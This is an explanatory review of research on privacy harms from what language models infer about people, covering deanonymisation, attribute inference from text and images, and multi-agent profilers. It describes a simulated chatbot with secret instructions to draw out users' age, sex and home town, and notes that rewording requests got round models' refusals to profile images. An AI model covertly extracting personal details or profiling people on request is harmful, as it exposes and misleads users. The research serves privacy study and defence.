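# Privacy harms from what AI can infer about people

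## What is the difference between a model remembering a fact and inferring it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, which creates two separate privacy risks. A model may memorise a passage from its training data, such as one containing someone's phone number, and reproduce it later. It may also infer a fact nobody wrote down by combining clues in its input with general knowledge. Researchers have studied inference much less than memorisation, and deleting data is much less effective against it.

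The standard example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), in which a pseudonymous Reddit user complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 answered that the writer came from Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason. A hook turn is a right turn made from the far left of the road, which Melbourne uses to keep the middle clear for trams. Like every example printed in the paper, the comment is synthetic, but its content is closely modelled on real posts.

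The answer, Melbourne, was a good guess. Cyclists also make hook turns in Denmark, and scooter riders make them in Taiwan, but Melbourne is the most likely place for a commuter complaining in English.

### Why deleting training data does not help

A model remembers a fact when it reproduces a training record that contains it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted artificial strings, known as canaries, in training data and measured how many they could extract. In 2021 Carlini and others went on to extract real training passages word for word, including personal details. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in their training data.

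That last finding suggests that developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated passages (deduplication) or stripping out names and numbers (scrubbing). *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) reviews evidence that removing exact duplicates substantially reduces memorisation and improves the model at other tasks. However, some leakage can survive both measures, and *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) points out that deduplication has to happen before training, so it comes too late for a finished model. The logic is still sound, because a model cannot repeat a record that has been removed from its training data.

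None of this affects the hook-turn guess. GPT-4 needed to have learned in training that Melbourne drivers make hook turns, a fact that is in any encyclopedia and concerns nobody in particular. The personal information came from the comment, which reached the model only when someone pasted it in. The model would give the same answer if its developer had deleted every record about this commuter or had never held one. To prevent such inferences by deletion, the developer would have to remove general knowledge such as Melbourne's traffic rules, regional slang and what plumbers earn, and nobody would want the resulting model.

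Staab and colleagues explain that a model can reveal a memorised fact only if it was in the training data, but can infer facts from any text it is shown. Even after a commercial tool had removed place names and similar details from the text, GPT-4 inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that inference also cannot be fully addressed by differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise so that no single person's record leaves a detectable trace.

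Remembering and inferring are harder to tell apart in an experiment than in theory. Reddit posts are probably in most training sets, so a model that seems to deduce a user's home town may have memorised it. Staab and colleagues tested for this and found that the models had memorised nothing from the study's dataset beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) offers less direct evidence. Its system got markedly better at identifying people when the models reasoned for longer, which would be unexpected if it were only reproducing memorised text. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular answer was remembered or inferred.

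### Terms

Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model. Privacy research keeps an older sense, which Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, gave as "to come to believe a new fact on the basis of other information". Some papers also apply the word to facts that a writer states outright and a model picks out. Monteiro and colleagues keep the narrow meaning. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with the manager or her health problem, yet the model can make a plausible guess at all three. A chatbot's "memory" feature stores what Alice said, but any conclusion the system draws from the stored items is inference.

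Such guessing produces inferred data, which is information about a person that someone derived or predicted. It differs from information the person provided, such as Alice's request, and from information the chatbot company observed, such as the time she typed it.

Three more terms come from European Union law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so a record without a name can still qualify. Special category data reveal traits such as health, sexual orientation, religion or political opinion, and get stricter protection. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and bears the legal duties. How well these definitions fit a fact that a model produces on request is disputed.

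Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigation that uses only publicly available sources. For example, a journalist might use it to work out where a video was shot. A model with a search tool can automate much of this work.

Tests of such systems often measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all the true cases that it finds. If a system examines 100 pseudonymous accounts, offers a name for 50 of them and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. An operator can raise precision by having the system withhold guesses when its confidence is low, but this lowers recall. Which number matters depends on the use, since a newspaper about to publish a name needs high precision, while a recall of 2% could be enough for a fraudster working through a million accounts.

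### Traits, places and names

Attribute inference is one of three tasks that people often confuse, though they need different evidence. It means guessing a writer's traits from their text alone, for example that they are about fifty, earn little and live in Melbourne. The same description would fit many people.

Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, without the coordinates that a phone may store in the file. This gives the location of the camera, but it takes a further inference to tell whether the photographer lives there or was on holiday.

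Deanonymisation ties a pseudonymous account to a real person. Lermen and colleagues break it into two steps: profiling the anonymous writer, which is a use of attribute inference, and matching the profile to a known identity. Unlike guessing a trait, matching requires a second source that contains the person's name, such as a LinkedIn page, so a model cannot name someone who has left no named trace anywhere. A wrong name can also do more harm than a wrong guess about income, because it identifies a stranger as the writer.

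Matching is much older than language models. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used the 1990 census to estimate that postcode, sex and full date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63% from the 2000 census, which is the safer figure to quote. Massachusetts had released the hospital records of state employees without names, and Sweeney identified the record of the governor, William Weld, using the Cambridge voter list, which she bought for twenty dollars. Six voters shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in the right postcode. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, matched records without demographics. They used the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, which Netflix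 had published without names for a competition. Anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within a fortnight could pick out the record in 99% of cases. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two people, each a far better match than the runner-up. After identifying them, they guessed at one person's politics and religion from the viewing history.

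Both attacks relied on tables with the same kinds of columns. Forum posts have no columns, and linking them to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues argue that this effort, more than any technical barrier, kept pseudonymous accounts safe. This protection is usually called practical obscurity, meaning that scattered public facts protect people as long as finding and connecting them takes too much work. Language models can read unstructured text with little human effort. They use clues a good investigator would also spot, so the main change is how much work it takes to identify someone.

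### Who does the inferring

Four kinds of actor draw inferences about people, each with different resources. A private individual, such as a stalker, a fraudster or a curious neighbour, usually has only public material and a chatbot subscription. Until recently, someone with only these resources was not much of a threat. In April 2025, social media users made a game of uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly.

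Lermen and colleagues expect some companies to connect seemingly anonymous forum posts to customer records they already hold, for use in advertising. States have the strongest reasons to identify the people behind pseudonyms, who may be dissidents or journalists, and can also compel others to hand over data.

AI providers don't have to search for personal information, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the provider's own model can draw conclusions from all of it. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own chat histories, and the participants were more curious than distressed. They were fairly comfortable with the provider making and using such inferences, but much less so with advertisers or outside apps getting them. Eighteen volunteers can't represent a billion users, and the distinction they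 made between the provider and advertisers is already blurring, since OpenAI has introduced advertisements that use the content of conversations. A chatbot's operator can also deliberately draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues simulated a bot with secret instructions to steer a friendly chat towards the user's age, sex and home town, and found that it could often infer them.

### Where the research has gone

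Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that privacy research has focused too heavily on memorisation. They sort privacy incidents into five kinds according to the model's role, and they add a third route besides remembering and inferring, which is that a model can look things up. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research tool found the name of somebody's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code, so it did not need to recall or infer the name. The name was already public, but hardly anyone would have looked for it there, and pets' names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

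Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to identify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer security between 2016 and 2025. To see how researchers had divided their effort, they also used the model to assign each paper to one kind of incident.

| Kind of incident | Part the model plays | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word leakage of training data | Data store | 48.4% |
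| Exposure of chats through a provider's breach or policies | None directly | 43.6% |
| Inference of traits from available material | Inference engine | 5.8% |
| Leakage of chats or documents by an AI agent | Autonomous agent | 2.0% |
| Collection of scattered public facts | Search engine | 0.2% |

They add that the danger of word-for-word leakage from a model's main training run is overrated, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on a small specialised dataset, where they cite a rise in memorisation from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. Their point about fine-tuning is more convincing than their dismissal of the main training run. One of the studies they cite for that dismissal is the 2021 attack that recovered personal details, and *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* notes that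 extraction still works on commercial models with safety mechanisms in place.

The count is less precise than its decimals suggest. A share of 0.2% is about three papers, and Mireshghallah and Li checked GPT-4.1's sorting on a sample of 50, which is too few to confirm its accuracy for a category that small. The shares also depend on how the categories were defined. Encryption and on-device computing count towards the exposure of chats because they could protect chats, whether or not the researchers had chats in mind. "Attribute inference attacks" count towards training-data leakage because security researchers often use the phrase for recovering a trait of someone whose record the model trained on. For most of the ten years, no model could have made the hook-turn guess, and Mireshghallah and Li observe that before 2024 the papers in the inference row dealt mainly with numerical representations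 of text. The table therefore describes a decade of papers and is a poor guide to how researchers divide their time now. It also omits conferences on human–computer interaction, which is Monteiro and colleagues' field. Still, only a very large correction would raise 5.8% to even a quarter.

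## How do harmless clues add up to a private fact?

GPT-4's guess that a commuter complaining about hook turns lived in Melbourne was a judgement of probability, like any other inference about a person. The guesser starts with a prior, the probability of the fact before any clues, and revises it with each clue. A few ordinary remarks can make the fact likely if each is much more common among people for whom it is true than among others.

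Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision. Let H be a hypothesis (the writer lives in Melbourne) and E a clue (the writer complains about hook turns). Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the clue if the hypothesis is true, P(E) is the overall chance of seeing it, and P(H | E) is the revised probability. The calculation is easier with odds, because the revised odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the clue is if H is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 English-language commenters lives in Melbourne and that Melburnians complain about hook turns 2,000 times as often as everyone else. A complaint about hook turns then raises the odds that the commenter lives in Melbourne from about 1:200 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. A language model doesn't write out this calculation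 before answering, but the calculation determines how confident any guesser should be.

Multiplying again for a second clue is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that the first doesn't make the second more likely. A second hook-turn comment from the same writer adds almost no evidence, because someone who has posted about hook turns once, such as a traffic engineer in Toronto, will probably do it again wherever they live. Multiplying by 2,000 a second time would give odds of 20,000 to 1 based on what is really one clue.

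### How few clues single someone out

EFF, an American digital rights group, measures clues in bits. Each bit halves the number of people who could match, so a fact true of a share p of people is worth −log₂(p) bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes just under 33 bits. Rarer facts are worth more, so living in Moscow gives 9.3 bits and living in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents gives 23.8.

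How private a clue feels has little to do with how much it helps identify someone. A web browser sends every site it visits a line of text describing itself. When EFF measured these lines, they carried about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, roughly as much as learning that someone lives in Melbourne.

When clues overlap, together they give less information than the sum of what each gives alone. A star sign gives 3.6 bits to someone who knows nothing else. If they already know that the birthday falls in December, learning "Capricorn" adds 1.6 bits, and if they know the exact date, it adds none.

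Staab and colleagues give an example of a profile with three entries: Melbourne, 47, female. Suppose her posts also show that she teaches in a primary school, speaks Greek at home and has just had a birthday.

| Clue | Share of those remaining | People who still fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 billion | – |
| Lives in Melbourne | 1 in 1,500 | 5.3 million | 10.6 |
| Woman | one half | 2.7 million | 1.0 |
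| Aged 47 | 1.3% | 34,600 | 6.3 |
| Primary school teacher | 2.4% | 830 | 5.4 |
| Speaks Greek at home | 2.2% | 18 | 5.5 |
| Date of birthday | 1 in 365 | 0.05 | 8.5 |

The last figure means that a chance match is very unlikely, so if she fits, she is almost certainly the only person who does. Without the Greek, the birthday would leave about two people.

The population figure comes from .id's *The top 50 largest cities and towns in Australia (2025 update)*, which covers the built-up area. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) uses a wider boundary and gives 5.4 million in *Capital city growth slows*, but this changes the estimate little. In ABS's *2021 Census All persons QuickStats*, 6.5% of Melburnians were aged 45 to 49, an average of 1.3% for each year of age. One half is a reasonable fraction for sex because Melbourne has 97.5 males for every 100 females, according to ABS's *Regional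 population by age and sex* (2026).

Occupation needs more care because it is related to sex. Jobs and Skills Australia's *OSCA Occupations*, a government listing, has 164,000 primary school teachers, and the agency puts total employment at about 12 million, so teachers make up 1.4% of workers. Applying that share to the 34,600 women would leave about 470. But the agency also reports that women are 85% of primary teachers and only 48% of all workers, so about 2.4% of working women are primary teachers, which leaves about 830. The job therefore narrows the search less than it first appeared to if the writer is a woman, and more if the writer is a man. Only about 0.4% of working men teach in primary schools, so a 47-year-old male teacher in Melbourne would be one of roughly 140.

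The figure of 830 is somewhat high because not every 47-year-old has a job. The figure of 18 is right only if Greek speakers are spread evenly across ages and occupations, and they may not be. Correcting these figures would not make her anonymous once her birthday is known, but a searcher would still need a source that lists her by name.

The table also assumes that the right person is somewhere in the pool. A system trying to match accounts to names often can't know that, and the prior then matters a great deal. Lermen and colleagues derive the effect on precision:

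Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. Of those accounts, the system names a fraction TPR correctly and a fraction FMR wrongly. FPIR is the fraction of the other accounts, the ones with no match, that it names anyway. Take a system with a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 2% and an FPIR of 1%. If every account has a match, 96% of its names are right. If only one account in a hundred has a match, the same system is right 33% of the time.

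### What a more capable model changes

How much a clue reveals depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has never heard of a hook turn can't use the comment to narrow down where it came from. Staab and colleagues found several cases where their human labellers had needed extra information but the models got the answer from the text alone.

A model can also read a long comment history at once. Ten independent clues that each halve the pool of candidates shrink it about a thousandfold, but a person skimming several hundred comments will miss most such clues because none of them stands out. For one of their Reddit experiments, Lermen and colleagues had one model discard generic comments and a second condense the rest into a list of telling details.

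Search tools add evidence that the text did not contain. Once a model has guessed a particular person, it can look up that person's other known details and drop the guess if they don't fit.

Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand. They estimate that models do the same work 240 times faster and at one-hundredth of the cost.

### The ceiling

However capable the model, it cannot get more out of the clues than the clues and general knowledge contain. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, use a quantity called min-entropy that expresses this limit. It depends only on the likeliest possibility:

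H∞(X) = −log₂ (probability of the most likely value of X)

The best possible guess is right with probability 2 to the power −H∞. If 830 women are equally likely, that probability is one in 830, and identifying the right woman would take 9.7 more bits of information. A much larger model with the same clues would do no better, and high confidence in its guess would be unjustified.

A searcher can be far more confident about a person's trait than about her name. If nine in ten of the 830 belonged to the same union, the searcher could be 90% confident that she was a member without knowing which of them she was.

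Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's posts in one Reddit film community with the same people's posts in others, and succeeded far more often when people had mentioned more films. With 90% of its matches correct, their system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The ceiling is some comfort to people who have posted little, but it rises with every new post, leaked database or searchable archive. Nobody can calculate it for a real posting history, because that would require knowing the true probability of every clue.

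### Why differential privacy does not help

Monteiro and colleagues' point that differential privacy cannot fully deal with inference follows from its definition. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for a randomised procedure K that produces outputs from a database. K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by at most one person's row, and any set S of possible outputs,

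Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The data holder chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's row can make any output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee limits only the effect of one person's row.

In an example from Dwork, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker. She would have paid the same if she had not taken part. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) agree that the study revealed more about the smoker, but they do not count this as a leak because taking part made no difference. They also point out that the finding may help a smoker quit.

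"Melburnians make hook turns" is the same kind of finding. A model trained with differential privacy should still learn it, because it doesn't depend on any single driver's record. Dwork and Naor note that for a group of c people the limit loosens to exp(εc), so the noise may hide a fact that appears only in one family's records, while the model still learns a city's traffic rules. The commuter's comment was not in the training data, so differential privacy does not protect it.

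In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger guarantee, under which access to a statistical database would not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can offer this in general. In their example, a person's height is assumed to be secret, and someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little from this alone, but with a database of average heights by nationality they can work out her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

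The proof generalizes this story to any useful database. It extracts a string of random-looking bits from database answers that outsiders cannot predict, then uses the string as a key to encrypt somebody's secret. Only people with access to the database can rebuild the key and read the secret. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this, because the construction can use codes that tolerate errors. The only databases that avoid the problem are those from which users learn nothing.

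Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived", and in practice nobody circulates scrambled secrets for others to unlock. The hook-turn example doesn't need a scrambled secret. The comment corresponds to the remark about Terry Gross, and GPT-4's general knowledge to the table of averages.

### Is it only imputation?

Long before language models, statisticians were filling gaps in records, a practice they call imputation. If a census form lacks an answer, they estimate it from similar people. In what security researchers call an "attribute inference attack", the attacker also fills in a missing field, but uses a model trained on the complete record. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked whether attackers learn anything this way that imputation would not supply without the model.

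Attacks that used a model to guess private facts mostly did little better than guessing without it. When the task was to guess race in census records, always naming the most common value was right 78% of the time. Imputation, which predicts a missing value from the rest of the record, was right 82% of the time. The best attack that saw only the model's answers reached 83%, and one published attack reached 6%.

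The result changed when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans had each method pick the 100 patients in Texas hospital data that it rated likeliest to be Hispanic. With 5,000 sample records to learn from, imputation was right about 62% of the time and a new attack that inspected the model's internal workings about 64%, which is no real difference. With only 50 sample records, imputation fell to 24%, while the new attack was right 50% of the time. The model supplied the population knowledge that the attacker lacked. Training with differential privacy did not remove the risk, for the same reason as in Mary's case.

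Jayaraman and Evans observe that researchers often treat learning about a population as science and therefore not a privacy risk. They reply that this holds only if the attacker already knows the population's patterns. Dwork and Roth's position is a sound account of what researchers owe study participants, but it does not settle what an insurer or a stalker can find out. Jayaraman and Evans have the stronger argument on that question, especially now that anyone with a chatbot subscription can get detailed knowledge of most populations.

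### Obscurity as a price

Very little of this arithmetic is new, and a patient investigator could always have done it. Practical obscurity, a term from American court rulings, lasts only while such work costs more than it earns. A search pays when

p × V > C

where V is what the searcher gains from success, p is the chance of success and C is the cost of the search. Suppose a fraudster would make $200 from learning who is behind an account and would succeed one time in ten, so that the search is worth $20. If a human investigator charges $500, the fraudster leaves the account alone. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile to run their AI agent, and at that price the fraudster goes ahead, and does the same for every similar account on the site.

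Cheaper searches most reduce protection for people whose secrets were never worth even an afternoon of anyone's time to uncover. They change less for a government hunting a particular dissident, because the information was always valuable enough to justify paying investigators.

Wrong guesses can also harm the searcher. A newspaper that names the wrong person may be sued for libel, for example, while a spammer or an anonymous harasser risks almost nothing. The inequality leaves out the harm to the person wrongly named because the searcher doesn't bear it.

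## How much can models infer about people from their words, clicks and pictures?

Researchers were inferring private traits from clicks well before chatbots were widely used. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) describes how Weinsberg and colleagues worked out people's gender from their film ratings alone. The best-known study, *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), collected the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers, roughly 170 each, along with their profiles and questionnaire answers. It then fitted a simple statistical model to find which Likes went with which traits.

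Given one gay man and one straight man, the model identified the gay man 88% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the same test, it scored 95% for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 93% for men from women, 85% for Democrats from Republicans, and 60% for whether someone's parents had stayed together until they were 21. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on weaker clues. Liking a page about curly fries was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

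In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site to test whether a classifier could pick out the gay person from a pair in which the other was heterosexual. With one photograph per person, the classifier was right for 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. With five photographs per person, it was right for 91% and 83%.

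Testing a classifier on pairs of one gay and one straight man makes it look more accurate than it would be in use, because far fewer than half of all men are gay. Wang and Kosinski worked through an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs each. Of the 100 men the classifier rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight.

Wang and Kosinski thought their classifier was partly detecting face shape, which they linked to hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) objected in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* that grooming and photo style could explain the result. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that a few yes-or-no questions about things like makeup, glasses and beards did nearly as well as the classifier. In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) trained new models on 20,910 dating photographs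 and got 68% for men and 77% for women. A model that saw only heavily blurred faces still got 63% and 72%, so most of the signal did not depend on fine facial detail. The objection looks right to me, since nobody has shown that face shape reveals sexuality, but the people in the photographs were still exposed, whatever the cause.

### Reddit comments in 2023

Each of these systems needed thousands of people with known traits to train on, and could guess only the traits it had been trained for. Off-the-shelf language models can guess traits without this training. Staab and colleagues gave nine of them 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users posted from 2012 to early 2016, and asked for three ranked guesses at each of eight traits.

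To create an answer key, two of the researchers read every profile and recorded the traits they could infer, rating how certain they were and how hard each trait was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, while the models got only the text. The test used the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of them, compared with 66% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51% for the smallest.

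| Trait | Labels | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income (in five bands) | 40 | 62.5% |

The difficulty ratings ran from 1 to 5. At level 1 the writer more or less states the trait, for instance by mentioning a finished master's degree. In a level 5 example, the writer recalls an elaborate baptism and being pushed around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, which points to Athens. The commercial anonymising tool described earlier helped most with the easy cases. These are GPT-4's results for the five traits the tool could handle:

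| Difficulty | Original comments | After the tool removed names, places, dates and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Level 4 breaks the pattern because its cases mostly required looking something up, such as where people drink a particular local drink. GPT-4 did this well until the tool deleted the drink's name. The last row has only 13 labels, so the drop there is a difference of one guess.

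The simulated chatbot, also run on GPT-4, was less successful. It held 224 conversations with 20 invented users, which GPT-4 played under instructions not to reveal their details. It got 59.2% of traits right (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). The figure for sex is unimpressive, since random guessing would get about half right. Nobody knows whether real people would reveal more or less than the invented users did.

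The models rarely refused requests to profile Reddit users. Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

All of these are 2023 models, several generations old.

### What the 85.5% leaves out

The human labels cover only what a person could work out. Eight traits for each of 520 users made 4,160 facts, and the researchers were reasonably sure of 1,066, about a quarter. GPT-4 demonstrably got about 22% of all the facts right. For the other three quarters, the comments contained either no clue or one that no human noticed, and the study doesn't show which.

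Human labellers may miss some clues in a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts and asked which of eight traits a model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. Researchers who spend hours on the task are surely better at it, but they make mistakes too. When Staab and colleagues had a second person label about a quarter of the dataset, the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were sure of. GPT-4 was right on 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors were probably the labellers' mistakes.

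Later studies have checked models' guesses against information outside the text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used flair, the tag that Reddit users can put beside their own names, to check guesses about the age and sex of 208 people who had written 93,591 comments. It first removed comments that stated either trait outright. GPT-4o, given each user's whole history in one prompt, got 92% right, counting as failures the seven histories that were too long for it. Flair may be out of date or a joke, and *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) criticises the same collection of Reddit users for relying on what people say about themselves. Even so, flair is better evidence of someone's age and sex than a researcher's guess.

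In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) masked names, places, organisations and numbers in academics' tweets, then had models infer facts about the academics. About 90% of GPT-5's inferences were correct when checked against the academics' homepages. For celebrities, they had GPT-4 grade the inferences using what it already knew about them, and I would not rely on those grades.

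Sampling is a harder problem. Staab and colleagues drew their comments from 381 forums that they expected to contain personal details. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit users they studied, who had posted 857 times each on average, may not represent the general population. The much larger RedDust dataset labels more than 300,000 Reddit users, but as *SPARC* (2026) explains, the labels come from users' own statements about themselves, so anyone who never made one is missing. Khan and colleagues partly addressed the sampling problem by keeping every eligible user with fewer than 100 comments, sampling a tenth of the busier ones and dropping the busiest, but they could still include only users with flair. None of these studies starts from a random sample of users whose traits have been independently checked, so none can show how exposed a typical user is.

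Base rates matter too, because always naming the most common answer can score well, as in Jayaraman and Evans's census test. Researchers can account for this by balancing the sample or by reporting what that strategy would score, and Staab and colleagues used one of these methods in each of two side experiments. In the first, GPT-4 had to tell the sex of 1,900 Twitter users, half men and half women, from 100 tweets each. It got 90.2% right, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% for the best specialised program in a 2018 competition. In the second, GPT-4 had to infer one hidden field at a time in the census records of 1,000 New Yorkers born abroad. It clearly beat always naming the most common answer, and for place of birth, income and sex it nearly matched a classifier trained on about 100,000 similar records.

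So GPT-4 does much more than guess from base rates, at least on those tests. But neither test used the Reddit profiles, and sex makes up a quarter of the Reddit labels. Without it, the headline accuracy falls from 85.5% to 81%. The often-quoted figure for three guesses, 95.2%, is affected more because some questions had so few permitted answers. Sex had two, so two different guesses always included the right one, and relationship status had four, so three different guesses covered all but one.

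### Newer models and agents

Real profiles are too sensitive to publish, so most newer work uses SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments. Language models wrote the comments in the role of invented people, which lets researchers check a model's guesses against known answers without exposing anyone real.

In a paper published at the ACL 2026 conference, Du and colleagues used it to compare the single-prompt method of 2023 with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents (model instances with separate jobs) that plan the work, collect posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. Averaged over the eight traits, the single prompt's accuracy rose only from 78% with GPT-4 to 80% with GPT-5. AutoProfiler reached 87% with GPT-4 and 90% with GPT-5.

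The agents' advantage over the single prompt disappeared in a second test, which weakens the apparent evidence that the method matters more than the model. Khan and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-4o on a filtered part of SynthPAI, where the single prompt scored 88.7% and the agents 88.3%. On real Reddit histories, the agents completed the task for only 144 of 208 users. Among users whom every system could handle, the agents scored 82% and the single prompt 95%.

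The scores also depend heavily on how each paper tests and marks the models. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on SynthPAI with the prompts from 2023, and GPT-4o scored 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%. GPT-4o's score is 18 points lower than the one Khan and colleagues got with the same basic method. The most likely reasons are that Khan and colleagues tested a selection of 700 labels and accepted broader answers, such as the right country where the label named a city. That gap is bigger than most of the gaps between models, so comparing scores across papers is close to useless.

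SynthPAI may also be too easy. Models wrote the comments, so the clues in them are likely to be ones that models recognise, and Wang and colleagues describe its traits as ones that models can reliably infer. It is useful for comparing systems under identical conditions, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how well models can infer things about real people.

The agents do infer a wider range of details. Du and colleagues didn't limit AutoProfiler to a list of traits, and it produced an average of 86 details for each of 250 Reddit users. Over half of the details were sensitive, covering matters such as health and relationships, and fewer than 5% of users had given an explicit identifier. AutoProfiler inferred one user's height from a remark about fitting into a Mazda Miata. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the details and found no errors among the 98% that the system had rated 4 or 5 out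 of 5 for confidence. They had only the posts to check against, so they could confirm that the details followed from the text but not that they were true. With GPT-4, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost about 59 cents.

A few posts provide much of the evidence for a model's guesses about a person. The system that Khan and colleagues built cites the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's history. They took 30 users about whom the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again, and 73% of the guesses were still right. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, 88% were still right. Deleting the cited posts doesn't remove all the evidence because people often repeat the same clue in more than one post.

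### Pictures and video

In 2024 Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues extended the Reddit experiment to photographs in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, which tested language models that also accept images. They chose mostly pictures with no people in them. In one, a dormitory room had a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall, and GPT-4V guessed that the occupant was from Wisconsin.

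The researchers labelled the pictures by hand, then read the poster's comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This is a better check than Staab and colleagues had, though a wrong label could remain if no comment mentioned it. The 554 labels covered attributes such as sex, age, income and education. Of seven models, the best got 77.6% right, and models with higher general ability did better. Some models refused up to 54.5% of plain requests, but rewording the requests got round this. When the researchers let GPT-4V choose details to enlarge, its accuracy at inferring a poster's precise location rose from 59.2% to 65.8%. Using a model was about 480 times faster than using a person, and 117 times cheaper.

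A collection of pictures can reveal more about a person than a single picture. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on linking facts about 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. About 60% of the widely used models could do this, with accuracy of up to 80%. Faces, fingerprints and names tied each person's images together, so the facts could always be linked, which may not be true of real photo collections.

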